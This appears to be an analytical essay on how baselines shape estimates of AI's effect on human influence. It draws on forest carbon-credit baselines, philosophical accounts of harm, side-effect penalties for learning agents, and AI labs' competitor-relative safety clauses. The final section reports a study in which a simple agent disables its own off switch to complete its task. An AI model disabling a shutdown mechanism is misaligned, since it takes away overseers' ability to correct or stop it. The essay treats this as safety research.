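Swinfield and colleagues examined why the baselines were too high. In the 17 projects that published maps of their reference areas, these areas were easier to reach than the project areas and had less forest left. In one Peruvian case, travel time averaged about 14 hours for the reference area and 25 for the project. Deforestation in the reference areas was about 1.7 times as high as in the researchers' control areas, though with so few projects this difference could be due to chance. The forecasting models then raised the baselines further, and probably contributed more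 to the excess than the reference areas did.

Developers also had a choice of four approved methods, each with its own settings. Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that developers tended to pick methods that gave high estimates. For most projects, the researchers found a more credible approved alternative. Both the developers and the bodies that certified the credits had a financial interest in high estimates. Manipulation would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show what any particular developer intended.

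The damage spread to projects that had done their work. Buyers who can't tell a sound baseline from an inflated one have little reason to buy credits based on either. The market for these credits has fallen to about a quarter of its 2022 value of $2 billion, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

Unlike with forest credits, some people benefit from high estimates of AI's effect and others from low ones, so each side has a reason to check the other's baseline. But forest baselines are easier to check. Satellites can measure how much forest is left, while researchers still disagree about how to measure human influence. The forest researchers also had thousands of unprotected areas to compare with.

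### Fixing the rules and choosing who applies them

Researchers can publish their choice of window, trend, donors, predictors and indicator before they see the outcome, which prevents them from trying several versions and reporting only the most favourable one. Ferman and colleagues (2018) point out that publishing these choices in advance is often impossible for synthetic controls, because the data from before and after the event already exist when the study begins.

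The same is true of AI's effects up to 2026, but not of later ones. Economists could publish now how they will calculate a no-AI labor share for 2030, including which data series they will use and how they will handle revisions to the data. This safeguard works even if AI has affected every country. But a rule fixed in advance can still be bad. Someone with a stake in the result can choose a biased one, and the forest baselines that developers fixed for ten years were often wrong for the whole period.

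Having someone with no stake in the result set the baseline addresses the bias more directly. Under newer REDD+ rules, developers no longer choose the reference area. Independent data providers calculate a baseline for a whole country or region from its average deforestation over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial but incomplete improvement. In regions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. A government could also join the scheme when it expects deforestation to fall, and earn credits for a decline that would have happened anyway.

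A statistical office or a panel of researchers could set the no-AI baseline for human influence, rather than an AI company or a campaign group. A neutral party may be harder to find than it is for forests. If the indicator measures how much a government depends on its citizens, that government has an interest in the result, and its statistical office may not be independent enough to ignore that interest.

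### Reporting several models together

A researcher who publishes several baselines side by side cannot hide how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. This is easy to do for human influence. For example, the three projections of the US labor share in 2025 gave very different estimates of AI's effect.

A range can mislead if its models share an error. All three of those projections count the inflation of 2026 as an AI effect once they reach that year, so agreement between them would not show that AI was responsible. An opponent of regulation could also manipulate the range by adding implausible models until it included zero, and then announce that the evidence was inconclusive. Publishing a rule in advance about which models to include would make this harder.

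### Placebo projects

None of these safeguards shows whether a method gives the right answer. Permian Global suggested testing methods on areas without projects, where the true effect is zero. *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits* (Rau, Holland and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 27 "placebo projects", areas of tropical forest that resemble REDD+ sites but have never been part of the scheme.

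They pretended that a project had started in each area in 2011 and estimated deforestation from then until 2021 in four ways. Three were forecasts that used only data from before 2011. The fourth matched each area with similar pieces of forest elsewhere and observed what happened to those after 2011. Because no project had actually started, a perfect method would reproduce the recorded deforestation. The table shows how much of the variation between areas each method explained, and its average error in either direction.

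| Method | Variation explained (%) | Average error (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past | 13 | 0.90 |
| Forecast from similar land in the region | 50 | 0.88 |
| Forecast from land that was in a similar state ten years earlier | 51 | 0.77 |
| Matching with similar forest over the same years | 85 | 0.48 |

The forecasts were too low on average, whereas the certified baselines were too high. Forecasting is therefore unreliable but doesn't always overestimate, which makes the choices of reference area and model look more important.

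Matching was biased too, with estimates about 0.3 points a year too high, so a project that did nothing would on average have earned some credits. In the 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues studied most closely, the typical reduction in deforestation was only 0.18 points a year. The two figures come from different areas, but some of the apparent successes may also be errors. Three of Rau's co-authors disclose that they hold posts at a charity that supports a crediting method based on this kind of matching, so it would be useful for an unconnected group to repeat the test.

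Rau and colleagues propose a public set of placebo areas, some for developing methods and others held back for testing them. These tests would expose a biased method before anyone earned money from it.

For human influence, the equivalent would be large societies that AI has not affected, and there are none. Researchers can instead use placebo dates, pretending that AI arrived in, say, 2005 or 2014 and checking how far the projection is from what happened next. The line fitted to the labor share from 2000 to 2014 would have failed such a test by 2019. Economists could run these tests for dozens of countries and start dates, and reject projections that are usually off by more than the effect being measured. The tests can't show how well a method would handle unprecedented events, and because the history is public, someone could design a method to pass them.

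### Revising the baseline

Regular revision prevents a forecast from counting for years after conditions have changed. Rau and colleagues suggest giving projects credits based on a forecast, which helps them raise money early, and then adjusting the number of credits as measurements from comparison areas come in. The UK's Woodland Carbon Code already lets landowners choose between credits based on a forecast and more valuable ones issued after verification.

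Revising a baseline works well for forests because researchers can still observe unprotected forest to see what would have happened without protection. A no-AI baseline for human influence can't be improved in the same way without societies unaffected by AI. The closest forest equivalent to a business-as-usual projection of the labor share is a forecast from an area's own past, which explained up to 70 percent of the variation over the first year but only 13 percent over ten years.

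The baseline can still be revised in some cases. If economists work out how much oil prices lowered the labor share in 2026, they can subtract that amount from the no-AI baseline, and they can replace old figures when a statistical office corrects them. The rules published in advance should include the dates of these revisions and the permitted reasons for them. Otherwise, a party that wants to show a large AI effect could correct for every event that raised the labor share and ignore those that lowered it.

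## Using a baseline to assign blame or set rules

A reliable estimate of how much influence people have lost is not enough to determine who is to blame or which rule would prevent further loss. Answering either question requires a baseline, and a baseline that suits one question may work badly for the other. Philosophers of law have long argued about which baseline defines harm, and AI researchers have tested several baselines on artificial agents.

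### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) compares two tests that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished for whether A's action harmed B. Under the worsening test, B's interests must be in a worse condition than before A acted. Under the counterfactual test, they must be in a worse condition than if A had not acted. Feinberg preferred the counterfactual test, while Perry prefers the worsening test. Applied to AI, the worsening test uses a historical baseline and the counterfactual test uses a no-AI baseline.

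Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual account more exactly. An event harms someone overall if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen. For AI, people can reasonably disagree about which world is closest.

The simplest temporal account of harm only compares before and after, and Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives an example where it fails. A doctor treats a patient whose illness is getting worse, and the treatment slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, so on this account the treatment was harmful. By the same reasoning, AI would be to blame if an index of human influence fell from 100 to 85, even if it would have fallen to 80 without AI. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds constant outside factors such as the illness, as medical researchers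 do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

Defenders of the historical baseline can avoid this mistake by adding a condition about causes. Zhou (2024) argues in *What it means for an event to harm* that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than before. The illness caused the patient's decline, so the treatment did no harm. Zhou treats suffering harm separately in *What it means to suffer harm*, where a person suffers harm by becoming worse off than before. This distinction is useful for the labor share because workers may have suffered a loss of influence since 2000 even if nobody can yet establish how much of it came from AI, imports or dominant firms.

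The condition about causes also has difficult cases. Suppose someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian falls and skins a knee. The push caused the pedestrian to be worse off than before, but Immerman thinks it did no harm overall, because the car would have done much more damage. Zhou's account is about harm in some respect, so under it the skinned knee can be a harm even if the push was good for the pedestrian on balance.

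### If finance would have taken the influence anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces a loss that another would have produced in its absence. Suppose an index of townspeople's influence over local firms stands at 100. In 2026 the firms hand their hiring and investment decisions to an AI system, and the index falls to 90. Without AI, an investment fund would have bought the firms in 2030 and made those decisions from its head office, which would also have lowered the index to 90. In 2032 the observed value and the no-AI baseline are both 90, so the measured AI effect is zero. The counterfactual account therefore implies that AI has done the townspeople no harm, even though the handover to AI caused the 10-point loss.

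Feinberg's reply to such cases would be that AI harms the townspeople between 2026 and 2030, when they have 10 points less than they would have had without it. Feinberg thought it fair to hold the first harmer responsible for the later damage as well, when only an unforeseeable fluke limited the harm. But this reply works only if there is a gap between the two dates. Perry imagines a fire that burns down a house at the exact moment when a second fire would have reached it. The owner is never worse off than they would have been without the first fire, yet it seems plain that the first fire harmed them.

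Perry's solution is to use different baselines for harm and compensation. Whether the fire did harm depends on what the owner had before, while the amount owed often depends on what the owner would have had without the fire. In an 1880 case, the British judge Lord Blackburn wrote that damages should put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong. If lightning would have burned the house down moments later, courts have generally awarded the owner nothing, or only the value of having the house for those few moments.

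Courts have made an exception when the other cause was also wrongful. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the railway's fire joined another fire and destroyed property that either could have destroyed alone. The court assumed that someone had wrongfully set the other fire, and held the railway fully liable because it would be unjust to let one wrongdoer escape liability by pointing to another.

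If we extend this reasoning to the town, the AI company has harmed the townspeople either way, but what it owes them depends on what would have happened otherwise. It might owe little if the fund's purchase would have been fair and lawful, and the full amount if another AI company would have wrongfully taken the same influence. The comparison with the courts is limited because firms can usually replace their managers' judgment with software legally. The argument is therefore about moral responsibility, or perhaps about who should pay a special tax, rather than damages under existing law.

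### Other replies to preemption

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) still compare what happened with an alternative, but they find the cause differently, by holding some facts about the actual world fixed when they remove the event. In the town, one such fact is that the fund did not take over. If we hold that fixed and remove AI, the index stays at 100, so AI caused the fall to 90.

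Their definition also needs a default, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than a possible alternative. The harm is "strict" if the person also would not have ended up worse off without the event. With a default of 100, AI strictly harms the townspeople, because they would have ended up at 90 without it too. If the fund would have lowered the index to 80 without AI, AI would still harm them, but not strictly.

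The result can depend on which alternatives people consider. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed the self-driving car only two actions, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary car, and can argue that the second was worse. Bob answers that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If that option counts and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. An AI company makes the manufacturer's argument when it says that a fund would have taken even more influence. The townspeople can reply that the company could have sold software that advised the firms' managers and left the decisions to them.

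Choosing a default raises the question of the baseline again. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who receives no tip is harmed if the default is a tip, as in the United States, but not in countries where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, but for human influence it also gives an interested party one more thing to choose in its own favor.

Immerman proposes instead that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This test correctly implies that an attacker who chokes someone harms them, even if he would otherwise have done something much worse. It also rules out a company's excuse that it would otherwise have released a more harmful product. But it doesn't show that the AI company has harmed the townspeople by 2032, because if the company had done nothing, the fund would have taken over and they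 would be no better off.

Derek Parfit suggested that events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, discuss a case in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. The victim would be alive if neither had fired, so the two shots together did the harm. Similarly, the town would still be at 100 if there had been neither the AI system nor the fund's plan to buy the firms. But this also blames the fund, which took nothing, and dividing the blame brings back the problem of dividing a loss among interacting causes.

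Carlson and colleagues also find a contradiction in Neil Feit's version of this reply, which is the best known. Suppose a patient takes two painkillers for a headache. Either pill alone would have cured it, but the two together also cause heartburn. The patient would have been better off taking only one, so each pill did harm. On Feit's account, the two pills together then did harm too. But taking neither would have been worse for the patient than taking both, so the pills together also did good, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

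This debate is still open. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that only some alternatives are relevant to a given situation. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) presents a new problem of this kind for the counterfactual account. No reply so far lets a court or regulator assign blame from the AI effect alone.

### Gains that never arrive

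The temporal account has trouble with cases where someone is prevented from becoming better off. In Feinberg's example, a kidnapper detains a model who would have won a million dollars at the Miss America pageant. Her bank balance is the same as before, but she is a million dollars poorer than she would have been. The equivalent for human influence is an index that stays at 100 but would have risen to 108 without AI.

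Perry replies that the model did lose something she already had, the opportunity to enter. This seems right for people who already had a definite prospect of more influence. For example, foreign residents would lose an opportunity if a parliament had passed a law giving them the vote from 2027 and the government then used AI surveillance to keep them from registering. The reply is weaker if the rise to 108 is only an economist's projection. Perry is unsure whether the model would have suffered the same harm if the organizers had cancelled the whole pageant.

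A historical baseline is especially hard to apply to young people, because the fall in their employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came mostly from reduced hiring. A graduate who can't find a first job has never had a worker's leverage and so can't have lost it. Perry discusses a similar problem, in which an injury to a woman before she conceives leaves her child with only one arm. He very tentatively suggests that the injury interferes with a natural potential. A graduate's prospect of a job is hard to call natural, because it depends on what employers want.

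The counterfactual account handles the missing gain easily but counts too much as harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Similarly, an AI company doesn't harm voters merely by deciding not to build a tool that would have helped them understand legislation. Distinguishing this case from the stolen opportunity requires a view about what people are entitled to, which neither recorded data nor a model of the world without AI can supply.

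### An agent that pays for its side effects

A rule has to do more than describe past harm correctly, because people and machines change their behavior in response to it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this with simple artificial agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so the researchers subtracted a general penalty for changing its surroundings:

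reward for the task − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the environment, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a second, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The measure d matters as well as the baseline. If it only records whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

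d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max[R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0]

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, on a scale from 0 (it never can) to 1 (it always can). The penalty rises with the number of states that have become harder to reach, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. The researchers also tested a related measure, attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals.

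One study compared three baselines in small grid worlds. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent can reach its goal square just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Sushi test | Vase test |
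|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Takes the person's sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for any lasting change, including one that somebody else makes. Nobody can restore the starting state once the person has eaten the sushi, so the agent stops the person from eating it. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In that case the vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then breaks it to end the penalty for the difference.

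These failures did not occur with every measure. When the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, the agent left the sushi alone. It did so only because returning was impossible whatever it did, which kept the penalty at its maximum. In the vase test, some penalties that ignored reversible changes also avoided the failure, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, the agent passed both tests under every measure.

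The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the agent isn't penalised for the coming damage. It isn't penalised when the vase breaks either, because by then the vase is already on the belt in the baseline and breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the state after its action and once from the state without that action. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalised as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

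### The same baselines in a law

Suppose a government charges an insurance company whenever its number of human clerks differs from a baseline, as a rough way of protecting human influence. If the baseline is the 1,000 clerks the company had in 2022, and 100 of them leave for better jobs, the company pays for a change that it didn't cause and that the clerks wanted. It then has a reason to make leaving harder, for example with contracts that forbid clerks to work for competitors, which is equivalent to taking the sushi off the belt.

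A no-AI baseline removes that incentive but may create another. Suppose a branch with 50 clerks would have closed without AI, but AI made it profitable and the company received a one-time grant for saving the jobs. If the company must pay for every difference from the world without AI, where the branch is closed, it can save money by closing the branch after it has collected the grant. In practice, a government would probably charge only for losses. The company would then have no incentive to close the branch, but it could do so without paying.

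With a stepwise baseline, the government would compare the number of clerks each year with the number there would have been if the company had made no new decisions about staff or AI that year. The company pays nothing for clerks who leave by choice, and it pays if it closes the branch it had saved. But suppose that in 2026 it stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to replace them. Hardly any jobs disappear at first, but in the 2030s older clerks retire without successors, and by then the baseline already assumes that the trainees were never hired. To charge the company in 2026 for this decision, the government has to forecast staffing for years ahead, and the company has an interest in distorting that forecast.

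The analogy has several limits. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator to work out the baseline, while a government would have to use economic models. The agent couldn't lobby for a different baseline. Its penalty also measured what the agent could still reach or achieve, whereas a law about human influence has to protect what other people can do.

It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a society. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that drives a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises in a hospital that already depends on AI to schedule operations. If "doing nothing" means switching the system off, almost any further transfer of decisions to AI will seem harmless.

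### Yearly limits and lost history

With a stepwise baseline, past losses become part of the baseline, because each year's comparison starts from the world that earlier decisions left behind. Krakovna and colleagues' agent still receives one penalty for each action, and these penalties add up. A rule that sets a yearly limit instead of a penalty doesn't add up losses across years, so losses that stay under the limit each year can accumulate without breaking the rule.

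Suppose a law lets AI lower an index of human influence by up to 3 points a year, measured against a stepwise baseline, and nothing else changes the index. Over ten years, the index could fall from 100 to 70 without anyone breaking the law. Each annual report would show a loss of 3 points, but a comparison with either the starting year or a world where AI had never arrived would show a loss of 30. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the cumulative loss and limiting that as well.

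### When a rival releases a similar model

Some AI developers already use a baseline that changes when their competitors act. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organization GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. A company that uses this approach may decide to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

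*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes an explicit clause that OpenAI added in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It first has to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It also has to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

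According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in effect since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

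A comparison with rivals is reasonable for estimating marginal risk, which GovAI notes is often the right measure because it shows how much a model increases the danger. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict limits on one company's model may inconvenience its users without making anyone safer.

Assigning responsibility by comparing each model with a world that still contains the other models has the same weakness as the counterfactual account. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent with neither of two similar models, 3 percent with either one alone, and 3.2 percent with both. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but withdrawing both would lower it by 2.2 points. The comparison therefore makes each company responsible for 0.2 points and neither responsible for the remaining 1.8.

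OpenAI's conditions limit how far this can go. Two companies that must each stay more protective than the other can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a newcomer with weaker safeguards lowers the minimum for every company that follows such a clause. The condition about overall risk also has the same problem as yearly limits, because several small increases could each seem acceptable compared with the risk just before them. Public acknowledgment helps because outsiders can add up the adjustments. A fixed baseline would also help. GovAI mentions one possible baseline, a world with only the models available in 2023.

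These clauses cover severe harms, and losing influence over an economy is slower, but the same reasoning could apply. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that give AI more control. Any one company could then say that if it had kept its human managers, its customers would have gone to a rival, so its decision to remove them changed almost nothing. This could be true of every company in an industry, even if together they had removed all of its human managers.

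### What caused the loss, and how much influence is left

People who want to restore human influence usually need to know what reduced it. If workers lost leverage because production moved abroad, a tax on AI won't bring it back. If AI is slowing a decline, banning AI would speed the decline, like stopping the treatment in Immerman's example. A no-AI baseline is therefore worth estimating even if it can't settle who is to blame. Some remedies work whatever the cause. For example, a government can send people money without first working out how much of the fall in their wages came from AI and how much from imports.

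People's ability to choose and carry out a remedy depends on how much influence they have left. Suppose AI alone lowers that influence from 90 to 70 points in one country. In another, influence falls from 45 to 40 points but would have fallen to 41 without AI, so the AI effect is 1 point, compared with 20 in the first country. People in the first country have more reason to blame AI, but those in the second may be closer to losing the ability to change anything.

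Perry discusses a related objection by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin to all comparative accounts of harm. On these accounts, someone whose condition goes from good to slightly less good is harmed, while someone whose condition goes from terrible to slightly less terrible benefits, even though the second person is still much worse off. Shiffrin would define harm by the condition itself, such as one that prevents people from shaping their own lives. Perry still thinks harm requires a worsening, but accepts that serious conditions deserve concern whether or not anyone has harmed the people in them. On either view, a low level of human influence is a reason for concern even if the AI effect is small.

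The level of human influence is especially important if losses can become permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues warn they can. To reverse a loss, people need votes that can change the law, work that employers would miss, or enough money to affect what firms produce. If a government no longer depends on its citizens for any of these, even a perfect estimate of the AI effect gives it no new reason to act. Nobody knows how low human influence can fall before this happens, and the threshold may differ between countries and types of influence.

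A baseline that prevents side effects well may not protect people's ability to correct course. Krakovna and colleagues also tested an agent that could disable its own off switch to finish its task. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in what it could reach or achieve. Leaving the switch alone would have ended the run early, so disabling it probably didn't reduce the agent's options. The agent left the switch alone when the penalty counted gains as well as losses. A law that only limits the AI effect could also fail to protect people's ability to correct course. Regulators would also have to check directly whether people can still shut down an AI system, vote out a government or refuse to work, even where the measured AI effect is close to zero.
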